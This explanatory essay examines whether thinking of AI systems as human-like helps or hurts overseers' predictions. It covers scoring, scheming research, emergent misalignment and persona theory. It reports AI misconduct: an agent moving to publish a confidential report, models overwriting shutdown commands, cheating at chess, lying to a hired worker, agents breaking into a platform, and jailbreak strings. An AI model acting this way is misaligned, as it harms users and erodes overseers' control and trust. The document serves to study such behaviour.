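# Anthropomorphic Mental Models of AI Systems and the Accuracy of Human Oversight

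## What overseers have to predict, and what it means to anthropomorphize an AI

People who supervise an AI system have to predict what it will do, and they often do this by treating it as if it were a person. For example, a software engineer may work with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. At the end of the day, the engineer can shut the agent down or let it work overnight unsupervised. Some companies already let agents work overnight. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions that research agents at Nuro, a maker of self-driving technology, work overnight and return finished code changes for people to review in the morning.

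When the engineer leaves the agent running at six in the evening, they are predicting how it will behave. They might expect it to repair the failing tests, and to wait for help if it gets stuck rather than delete half the project to make the errors go away. Nobody can check that prediction at the time, so the engineer relies on their mental picture of the agent.

Approving actions one at a time requires the same kind of prediction over a shorter period. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence. An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands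 early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic published the result to support an automated check that it was making the default. Even so, a person who approves nearly everything is in effect relying on a single prediction that the agent will behave, which is correct on most days.

An overseer is a person who judges, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. An overseer need not approve every step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the same coding agent, experienced users let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that oversight depends on being in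 a position to step in at the right moment. To do that, the overseer still has to predict which moments to watch.

### Mental models, anthropomorphism and goals

A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to explain and predict its behaviour. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes mental models as partial, changing and sometimes wrong. It separates functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which also cover how it works. For example, drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who know only how to operate it. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model lets a user mentally simulate the system and know the limits of its abilities. The same review notes that people who are getting to know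 an AI system imagine themselves in its place, doing its work. Overseers of agents have to do this while also doing their own jobs. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they must keep track of a large, mixed stream of information that arrives while the agent is running.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human-like mental states, goals or character to something that is not human, whether or not the attribution is accurate. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as an act of interpretation that may or may not be supported by how the system is built and behaves. Other writers use the word more loosely. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 robotics studies that found seven different definitions, though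 the most common practice was to give none.

Experts also describe AI systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, searched the abstracts of computer science papers for sentences in which a language model judged that "he" or "she" would fit the system better than "it". Among papers on large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measures only wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "hallucinates" can still predict its errors from a table of past error rates.

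Goal attribution means explaining or predicting behaviour by naming something the system is trying to bring about. It overlaps with anthropomorphism without being the same thing, because the goal someone names need not be a human one. Anthropic describes a session inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then moved to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, until an automated check blocked it. An observer who had attributed one goal to the agent, getting the report delivered somewhere, might have seen this coming. An observer who pictured a human colleague would probably have expected something else, because a colleague who wants to deliver a report usually also wants to keep it confidential and to keep the job. Both observers name a goal, and the second brings in the rest of human motivation with it. (A single anecdote, read in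 hindsight, can't show which habit predicts better in general.)

### Behaving like a human, seeming human, and prediction by analogy

Arguments about anthropomorphism often slide between three things: what a system does, how it strikes people, and how people go about predicting it.

Human-like behaviour is a property of the system, so an assistant that writes "Sorry, I missed that" produces human-like text whether or not anyone reads it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, reserve the word "humanlikeness" for features that designers put in to mimic people, and complain that researchers regularly confuse it with what people then attribute to the machine. Axelsson and Shevlin call the designer's part "anthropomimesis". Language models can also pick up human-like behaviour from their training data, and *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*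 (2026) includes expressions that emerge this way without anyone having planned them.

Whether something seems human depends on the observer, and very little can create that impression. In a classic experiment that Freire and colleagues recount, people watched triangles and other simple shapes move around a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear.

*Anthropomorphizing Technology* summarises an influential 2007 account of prediction by analogy, in which the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people guess at the hidden workings of a non-human thing from what they know about themselves and about humans in general. Either kind of knowledge can mislead people when they predict what an AI will choose. The error is called self-projection when they wrongly expect the AI to choose as they would, and anthropomorphic projection when they wrongly expect it to choose as the average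 person would.

A person can have the impression that an AI is humanlike without using human behavior to predict what it will do, or the reverse. An engineer may thank the agent and feel that it is a friendly colleague, yet still check every command. Another engineer may regard the agent as just a statistical model, yet expect it to cut corners on dull work because the people who wrote its training text did.

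Deciding to treat a machine as human also leaves most of its behavior unpredicted. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker thinks it is frightened, while another thinks it is politely making room. Both treat the robot as human, but they presumably expect different things to happen if the person keeps walking. The overseer of a coding agent could likewise model it on a careful senior engineer or an eager intern, who behave differently.

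None of this requires knowing whether AI systems are conscious. Freire and colleagues separate "as-if" descriptions, which use words like "goals" or "memory" to describe how a system functions, from the claim that the system understands or feels anything. There can be good evidence for an as-if description without any evidence for that further claim. Oversight accuracy, meaning how well an overseer's predictions match what the system does, concerns as-if descriptions. For example, an overseer can check a prediction that an agent will delete the log files without knowing whether the agent experiences anything.

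### How a language model becomes an assistant

The human template has some initial appeal because of how developers make these systems. In the first phase, pre-training, they adjust a neural network until it is very good at predicting how text continues, using books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires some model of the people in it. For example, to continue a story about two rivals for a job, a network has to represent what each of them wants. A pre-trained model will continue any document, so to get an assistant, developers format the document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues treat this Assistant as a persona, meaning a character that the model simulates. In the second phase, post-training,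 developers adjust the network further to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and accurate and less harmful. These systems therefore learn from human writing, but the network and its training have little in common with a brain or a childhood.

System prompts and visible reasoning also matter to an overseer. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation, covering, for example, the assistant's role, its rules and the tools it may use. Users often can't see it, and two agents that run on the same model can behave differently because their system prompts differ. Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Overseers read it to try to spot a bad plan before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this monitoring as a real opportunity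 for safety but concedes that some misbehaviour will go undetected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists this monitoring among the techniques that developers now use and warns that future systems may not reason in readable text.

### How to score a prediction

If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 scenarios, an overseer who always predicts that it will behave is right 90% of the time but detects no misbehaviour. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of correct predictions, is therefore a poor measure of how well an overseer detects misbehaviour whenever misbehaviour is rare, as it is for most overseers.

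A better test asks the overseer for a probability of misbehaviour in each scenario and compares it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of scenarios, pᵢ is the probability of misbehavior the overseer gave for scenario i, and yᵢ is 1 if the model misbehaved and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The overseer who always says "it will behave" is in effect giving 0% every time. That adds 0 for each of the ninety harmless scenarios and 1 for each of the ten bad ones, so the score is 10/100, or 0.10. A second overseer says 10% every time, which adds 0.81 for each bad scenario and 0.01 for each harmless one, for a score of 0.09. A third says 60% on the ten bad scenarios and 10% on the rest, and scores 0.025.

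The second overseer is perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The stated figure is 10%, and the model misbehaves 10% of the time. But this overseer has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out badly. The third overseer separates good cases from bad perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the "60%" cases all go wrong and the "10%" cases never do. *Doubly Optimized Calibrated Support Vector Machine (DOC-SVM)* shows how to derive a division of the Brier score into two parts that correspond roughly to calibration and discrimination. The parts for the three overseers are as follows.

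| Stated probability of misbehaviour | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration | Part due to poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10% every time | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 60% on the ten bad cases, 10% on the rest | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |

Poor calibration can lead even an overseer who discriminates well to make bad decisions. Suppose a wrecked project is twenty times as bad for the engineer as a lost night of work. Leaving the agent on then makes sense only if the chance of misbehaviour is below 5%. The third overseer never predicts less than 10%, and so shuts the agent down on all hundred nights, as the second does. But the third overseer's problem is easy to fix, because anyone who looks at the record can learn to read "10%" as "safe" and "60%" as "stop". The second overseer's predictions can't be fixed this way, because they don't distinguish bad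 nights from good ones.

Overseers get the best Brier score on average by stating the true probabilities, so they gain nothing by shading their answers. The score is easy to misread, however, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses several mistakes. A low score doesn't establish good calibration, as the third overseer shows. Scores from different sets of cases can't be compared, because some cases are harder to predict than others. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.25. The score also doesn't account for whether a forecast is too high or too low. When the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecaster who says 0% expects a score of 0.10, while one who says 25% expects 0.1125. If the event is misbehaviour by an AI, the overseer who rules it out altogether scores better on average than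 the one who worries somewhat too much, though most people would rank them the other way round as guards. Many experiments on people and AI report only plain accuracy or a measure of their own, such as simulatability (how well an observer can predict a model's output on a given input). Those results also need to be checked for whether participants could tell the bad cases from the good ones or just knew the average.

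### Three views of the human template

Researchers disagree about whether thinking of an AI as human-like makes such predictions better or worse. One view is that it misleads. Ibrahim and Cheng hold a mild version of this view, which concerns research more than day-to-day supervision, and they grant that human-like assumptions have often been useful. Marks and colleagues argue that people can predict today's assistants well by thinking of them as human-like, because training on human text has made the assistants behave in human-like ways. A third view is that overseers may attribute goals to an AI as long as they don't assume the goals are human ones. This is close to what Freire and colleagues call an "agentic tool", a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, without anyone needing to ascribe human intentions or motives to it.

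## The case that human-like attributions mislead overseers

Decades before language models existed, users attributed understanding and empathy to a program called ELIZA, as Ibrahim and Cheng recount. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA in 1966, and it held conversations by simple pattern-matching. A program of this kind can turn "I am worried about my exam" into "Why are you worried about your exam?" without storing anything about exams or worry. *The Language Trap* points out that image and music models, which work on the same basic principles as language models, rarely lead anyone to wonder whether the system has a mind. If that is right, people are responding to fluent language rather than to anything they know about how the systems work.

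Human-like names can mislead experts too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he wrote that such a programmer assumes what he ought to demonstrate and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested renaming the part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some of the work of understanding. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that represented happiness by linking a HAPPINESS node to a STATE-OF-MIND node. Once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive.

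Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of benchmarks such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Programs could do well on many of these tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts, but after they beat human scores, news outlets reported in headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

McDermott's complaint needs some adjustment for language models. A programmer in 1976 wrote "UNDERSTAND" into the code before the program had done anything, whereas researchers apply "deceive" to something a language model has already done, so the word has at least some evidence behind it. The renaming test is still useful because an overseer can describe what the model did without the human word and ask whether it is still as impressive or as alarming.

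### What the word "knows" implies

The best-known philosophical statement of this view is *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Shanahan imagines that Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda. Her friend Bob answers "Burundi", and so does BOT, a question-answering system that uses a language model. Alice might naturally say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

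When Bob answers, he understands that a person has asked him something and wants to inform her. He can check his answer by looking at a map or asking someone, and he will change his mind if he turns out to be wrong. The word "know" normally implies all of this. BOT instead answers Alice by continuing a scripted dialogue, using a language model that assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Shanahan argues that assigning "Burundi" a high probability after "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing a fact about Africa. A model also assigns "little" a high probability after "twinkle twinkle", which nobody would call knowing a fact.

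Shanahan doesn't object to all anthropomorphic language. Saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park is harmless because nobody then tries to reason with the phone. This is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. Language models are a harder case because treating them as people sometimes works. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its performance on reasoning tasks. Shanahan presents this as a temptation to anthropomorphize, but someone who expected the model to respond as a person would have correctly predicted the improvement.

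The argument is also weaker for today's agents than it was for BOT. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as developers add abilities such as running code or controlling a robot. The word suits creatures that find things out and then act differently, as when a person walks over to a pot to see whether it is full of water. BOT can't do that, but a coding agent does something like it when it opens a file, finds that a function is missing and changes its plan. An overseer who says the agent "believes" the function is missing will probably predict its next few steps quite well.

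Critics of the human template argue that people see a system do one thing, describe it with a human word, and then expect everything that goes with that word in a person. Shanahan writes that the "behavioural expectations that go hand-in-hand with such talk" depend on an evolutionary history that humans share with each other but not with language models. Mitchell similarly argues that because people who have learned something can usually apply it in a new setting, they expect the same of a machine that has "learned" a skill, and are often wrong. The engineer with the coding agent might make this mistake with the word "checked". A colleague who says "I checked the tests" has probably run them and would be embarrassed if they failed, but an agent might write the same sentence after running half of them or none.

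Mistakes of this kind can make an overseer too trusting or too fearful. Someone told that a system "understands" may rely on it for work it can't do, while someone told that it "schemes" may expect long-term plotting from a model that behaved oddly in one test. Shanahan also warns against picturing a model as an average person, because it draws on text by a huge number of people. It can be expert in many fields and still do worse than an individual human in other ways.

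Mitchell and Shanahan argue from how the systems work. Neither asked people to predict what a model would do, as experiments on anthropomorphic projection do, so their work can't show how often describing models in human terms makes predictions worse.

### Human assumptions in AI research

Ibrahim and Cheng look for the assumptions behind the words. They identify five in research on language models:

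- Human-like methods are the best way to train a model.
- A model has to reason about human values in order to be safe and helpful.
- Researchers should measure a model's abilities in the ways they measure a person's.
- Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgments of intention, or of good and bad.
- Talking with a model works like talking with a person.

Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to explore alternatives alongside these assumptions, not to abandon them.

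One alternative challenges the assumption that reasoning has to happen in human language. When a model reasons in text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and converts it into probabilities for the next word. It then picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Hao and colleagues, whose work Ibrahim and Cheng describe, left out the conversion. Their model feeds the hidden state straight back in as its next input, so it can carry out intermediate steps without putting them into words.

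It also suggests that a person thinking aloud may be a poor analogy for a model's visible reasoning, since a model can do useful work without words. An overseer may not want developers to adopt the method, because there would be no visible reasoning to monitor.

Another alternative, reasoning from how a system was trained, directly helps with prediction. McCoy and colleagues, whom Ibrahim and Cheng also discuss, asked what mistakes a system would make if it had learned by predicting the next word. They found that models' failures depend on how probable a task or example is, even in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. An overseer who pictures a competent person would have little reason to expect this, because someone who can do a common sum can usually do a rare one too.

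Describing models in human terms can also limit the remedies people try. If researchers call a model's habit of agreeing with users "sycophancy", they may respond with prompts about independence and self-assertion, as if advising a timid employee. When a model seems to deceive, Ibrahim and Cheng suggest thinking of it as playing a role, which Freire and colleagues also recommend. Researchers would then look for causes in the training text, the post-training and the situation, and would be slower to conclude that the model has a deceitful character.

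### Scheming models and signing apes

In AI safety, "scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the people in charge don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compares experiments that report scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

The most famous of these apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers thought she had put together a new phrase. But researchers at the time mostly recorded the most impressive episodes and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's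 "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange. The apes may have been signing more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming, though not in every study. They complain that researchers rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't justify. For example, in one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, and it did, as would any model that follows instructions. Another study reported that models cheat at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as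 cheating, when they may just have been bad moves.

Their objection to mental language is clearest in their response to a paper reporting that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". The researchers had shown models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, which doesn't mean it knows whether its own computer is indoors. An overseer who took "know" in the human sense might expect a model to behave differently whenever someone tests it, but that would need separate evidence. Summerfield and colleagues also reserve "deception" for cases where a model gives false information while holding accurate information, because a model that is merely mistaken also says false things.

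Summerfield and colleagues also propose a control condition for experiments in which researchers tell a model both to complete a task no matter what and to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes avoids shutdown. The control would present the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, by instructing a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If its responses are inconsistent just as often, there is less reason to think that the first model wanted to survive.

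The result would matter to an overseer. If conflicting instructions cause the problem, clearer instructions should fix it, but if the model is trying to preserve itself, it may resist shutdown even when the instructions are clear. Not all the existing evidence favours conflicting instructions as the explanation. In one shutdown experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when researchers had explicitly told them not to.

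Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor who plays a gangster. The audience learns little from the performance about how the actor behaves off stage. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a criminal character from one contrived scenario, but it is less reassuring when an agent has access to real files. Unlike a killing in a play, deleting those files does real damage, whatever role the agent is playing.

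### Two public statements of the view

In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on a talk show that OpenAI's GPT-4 had failed to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had then asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people, to solve it. According to Harari, when the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. He concluded that GPT-4 could manipulate people. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter in Quanta Magazine, calls this account "wildly misleading" and argues that such tales "say more about us than they do about language models".

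Summerfield and colleagues correct Harari's version on two points: a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and the researcher did the browsing because the model couldn't. They also say it is unclear whether the researcher hinted that the model should lie. They say the transcript isn't public, but Quanta Magazine cites transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. Anyone who believed Harari's version would expect GPT-4, by itself, to devise a plan to recruit people and carry it out. The corrected version supports a narrower prediction, still useful to an overseer, that a model with a plan and a human helper may make up an excuse.

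Leif Weatherby made a broader version of the argument in the New York Times that October, in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (Weatherby, 2026). Weatherby allows that some human language is harmless, such as addressing a chatbot as "you", but argues that the harmful kind feeds panic about out-of-control AI, starting in research and spreading to headlines and policy. According to the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, Weatherby's book *Language Machines* argues that language models have no minds or intentions, and prove that language needs neither.

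Weatherby criticizes Anthropic researchers for comparing AI models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to live up to it. The researchers suggested that a model which learns to cheat in one area may take on the identity of a wrongdoer and misbehave more widely. Weatherby objects to talking about programs as if they had souls, but the comparison also implies a prediction that experiments can test. If models that learn to cheat on one task also misbehave on others, an overseer who inferred a generally bad character from "cheating" will have predicted correctly, whether or not the model has a soul. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise the care taken in a study of "emergent misalignment", which found that narrow extra training can make a model misbehave broadly.

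### When a mechanistic picture mispredicts

Avoiding human comparisons can also mislead overseers. An overseer who thinks of an agent as "just a program" may rule out coordinated or strategic behaviour, and so never watch for it. *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) makes this argument about the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Goedecke says that people who saw AI as human-like had long predicted that agents would coordinate, while some critics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025.

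This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasoned from how language models work to what they could never do, but not of every critic of human-like language. Shanahan stresses that a language model does much more than paste together pieces of its training text. A year before the break-in, Summerfield and colleagues gave three reasons to expect scheming without assuming a human-like mind: badly specified rewards can lead a model to harmful methods, its training text is full of human schemes, and agents already set intermediate goals that nobody gave them. These reasons make strategic behaviour plausible, but the engineer can't use them to predict which night it will happen. The human template gives more specific predictions, some of which will be wrong.

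Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, objected when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as "civilizations". In a reply quoted in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), Seth agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and called for much better testing and containment, but described Patel's language as "dangerously misleading". On this view, a company can prepare for bad behaviour without describing it in human terms. That works well for someone designing a secure test environment, but is less help to an engineer who has to decide whether to leave an agent running tonight.

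Other replacements for human-like language have the same weakness. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by their function and assigning agency to the people who use them. This makes it harder to blame a machine for a human decision, but an agent may work overnight with no user directing it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues) compares large models to writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have learned. The comparison may well be right about the models' effect on society, but it doesn't help overseers anticipate what an agent might do to their files while unsupervised.

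Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. They reply that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone judges the evidence, and that letting them do so encourages groupthink. An overseer can follow this advice and still shut down an agent as a precaution, without believing that it is likely to misbehave.

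## The case that human-like models predict AI assistants well

Psychologists argued about describing animals in human terms long before language models existed. At the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology, researchers spent two years trying to describe the temperaments of adult chimpanzees without such terms. Donald Hebb's *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946) reported that they ended up with a very long list of separate acts and could find no pattern in it. Descriptions in openly human terms, such as "friendly but quick-tempered", worked much better, and a newcomer who had heard them could handle the animals safely.

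Hebb thought words like "shy" were useful for describing chimpanzees because they summarised behaviour over time. A "shy" chimpanzee avoids strangers but not people it knows, so a newcomer who hears the word knows what to expect in both cases, whatever the animal may feel. He thought the real mistake was "inventing similarities that do not exist".

Hebb offered this as an observation and did not measure how well newcomers predicted the chimpanzees' behavior with and without the human terms. The laboratory's records also show how such terms can mislead. The staff regarded one chimpanzee, Bimba, as friendly but quick to anger, and another, Pati, as hating people. They remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked, and Pati's as stealthy. Once they began recording the attacks, they found that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, though she also had more opportunities, and that Bimba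 sometimes lured people within reach by seeming friendly.

The staff usually refused to name an emotion, even for animals they had watched for years. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt later used the term "critical anthropomorphism" for a similar discipline, in which researchers use human experience to form hypotheses about an animal and then test them against what they know of the species. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite error "anthropodenial", the refusal to grant an animal human-like qualities without grounds for refusing.

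Chimpanzees resemble people partly because the two species share ancestors. Extending Hebb's point to language models requires another reason to expect a resemblance, and Marks and colleagues find one in the training text.

### How the persona selection model works

According to the persona selection model, published in February 2026, a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training. At that stage the Assistant's character is unsettled and could turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with a response and serves as evidence about the Assistant. The network gives more weight to the kinds of character who would have responded that way and less to the kinds who wouldn't. Some uncertainty about the Assistant remains after post-training, and the conversation itself can shift the balance between characters further. Under this model, people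 can predict the system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

The weighing of evidence resembles Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses about the Assistant, the rule is:

odds after the example = odds before × P(response | malicious) / P(response | well-meaning)

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to give a certain response. One training example of that response raises the odds to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Two examples raise the probability to about 9%, three raise it to about 50%, and a few hundred would leave almost no doubt. Marks and colleagues think that strictly equating training with this kind of updating goes somewhat too far, but the arithmetic shows how a character that was very unlikely at first could become the most likely one.

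Under the model, the Assistant can sometimes be unlike a human. Marks and colleagues started one of Claude's private reasoning passages with words about not revealing its secret goal, and Claude continued with "making paperclips". Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. In such cases, an overseer may predict the Assistant's behavior better by considering how AIs behave in science fiction than by asking what a person would do.

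### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues did the most to popularize this account. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the team fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on answers to ordinary programming requests. The answers all contained security flaws, with no warning to the user. Afterwards the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

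According to the persona selection model, the network trained on insecure code learned something about the Assistant's character as well as about code. Someone who quietly puts flaws into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and would also behave badly elsewhere. A control experiment by Betley's team fits this explanation. They kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. An overseer who looked only at the code would have expected both versions to have the same effect.

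The control resembles a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts so that bad behaviour no longer suggests a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples during training. Without the instruction, the trained model did not show the broad misalignment. The technique also works on harmless traits. In a small experiment, Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

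A related experiment is harder to explain without thinking of the model as playing a character. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states.

These results partly answer Weatherby's complaint about comparing models to Edmund in *King Lear*. An overseer who inferred a bad character from the insecure code would have foreseen trouble outside programming, unlike one who expected only bad code. But the first overseer would still have been wrong about most individual answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. A person who hated humanity would presumably show it more often or hide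 it better.

### Evidence from inside the network

If the Assistant is a character built from training text, the network should represent it the same way it represents other characters. Researchers can look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activations into "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which one feature had an especially strong effect on emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The model misbehaved more when the researchers strengthened the feature and less when they weakened it.

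Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found something similar in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could also return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

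Nadaf tested whether the bad character existed in the model before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave him a small set of directions that represented who was speaking. He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

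This is good evidence that the effect depends on something like a character. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so some of the protection may have come from the model learning less. Nadaf studied one model, which had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pre-training.

Other work traces the Assistant back to pre-training. Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space along which the Assistant lies close to helpful professionals. The same direction exists before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that pre-trained models encode emotion as accurately as the finished assistants. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find it easier to interpret what a model kept from pre-training than what it learned later,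 which would lead them to overestimate how much of the assistant comes from human text.

### Mistakes that people rarely make

AI assistants sometimes behave in ways that do not fit any character. They have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and corrected itself. Researchers can also find strings of near-gibberish that cause a model to comply with harmful requests, though no one would expect gibberish to persuade a principled person.

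Marks and colleagues call this "complicating evidence" and attribute it to the network simulating the Assistant poorly. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the right figure. Similarly, the network may be simulating a competent Assistant, but inaccurately. On this view, the human template predicts what the Assistant will try to do, but not whether it will succeed.

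The explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it is less helpful to an overseer, who has to predict what the system does rather than what it was trying to do. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since defenders can attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the network. They would need to say in advance which failures come from the character and which from the network. The engineer with the coding agent could reasonably use the human template to predict what the agent will attempt, and use test results and past error rates to judge whether the work is good.

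### The character and the network

Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs or values to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story, but risky to attribute them to the network. This partly answers Shanahan's objection to the word "know", because they can accept the objection for the network and still discuss what the Assistant knows.

The distinction only helps an overseer if the Assistant accounts for what the whole system does. By "agency" Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about the future and acting to bring them about, and they leave open whether all of a system's agency belongs to the Assistant. They describe a range of possibilities:

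- On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation and wants nothing, so understanding the Assistant is enough.
- On the "router" view, post-training has added a simple mechanism that chooses between characters, and its choices can serve a goal that none of the characters has.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that suits it.

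They also consider a human-like actor behind the Assistant, and a story that turns out badly without any character planning it.

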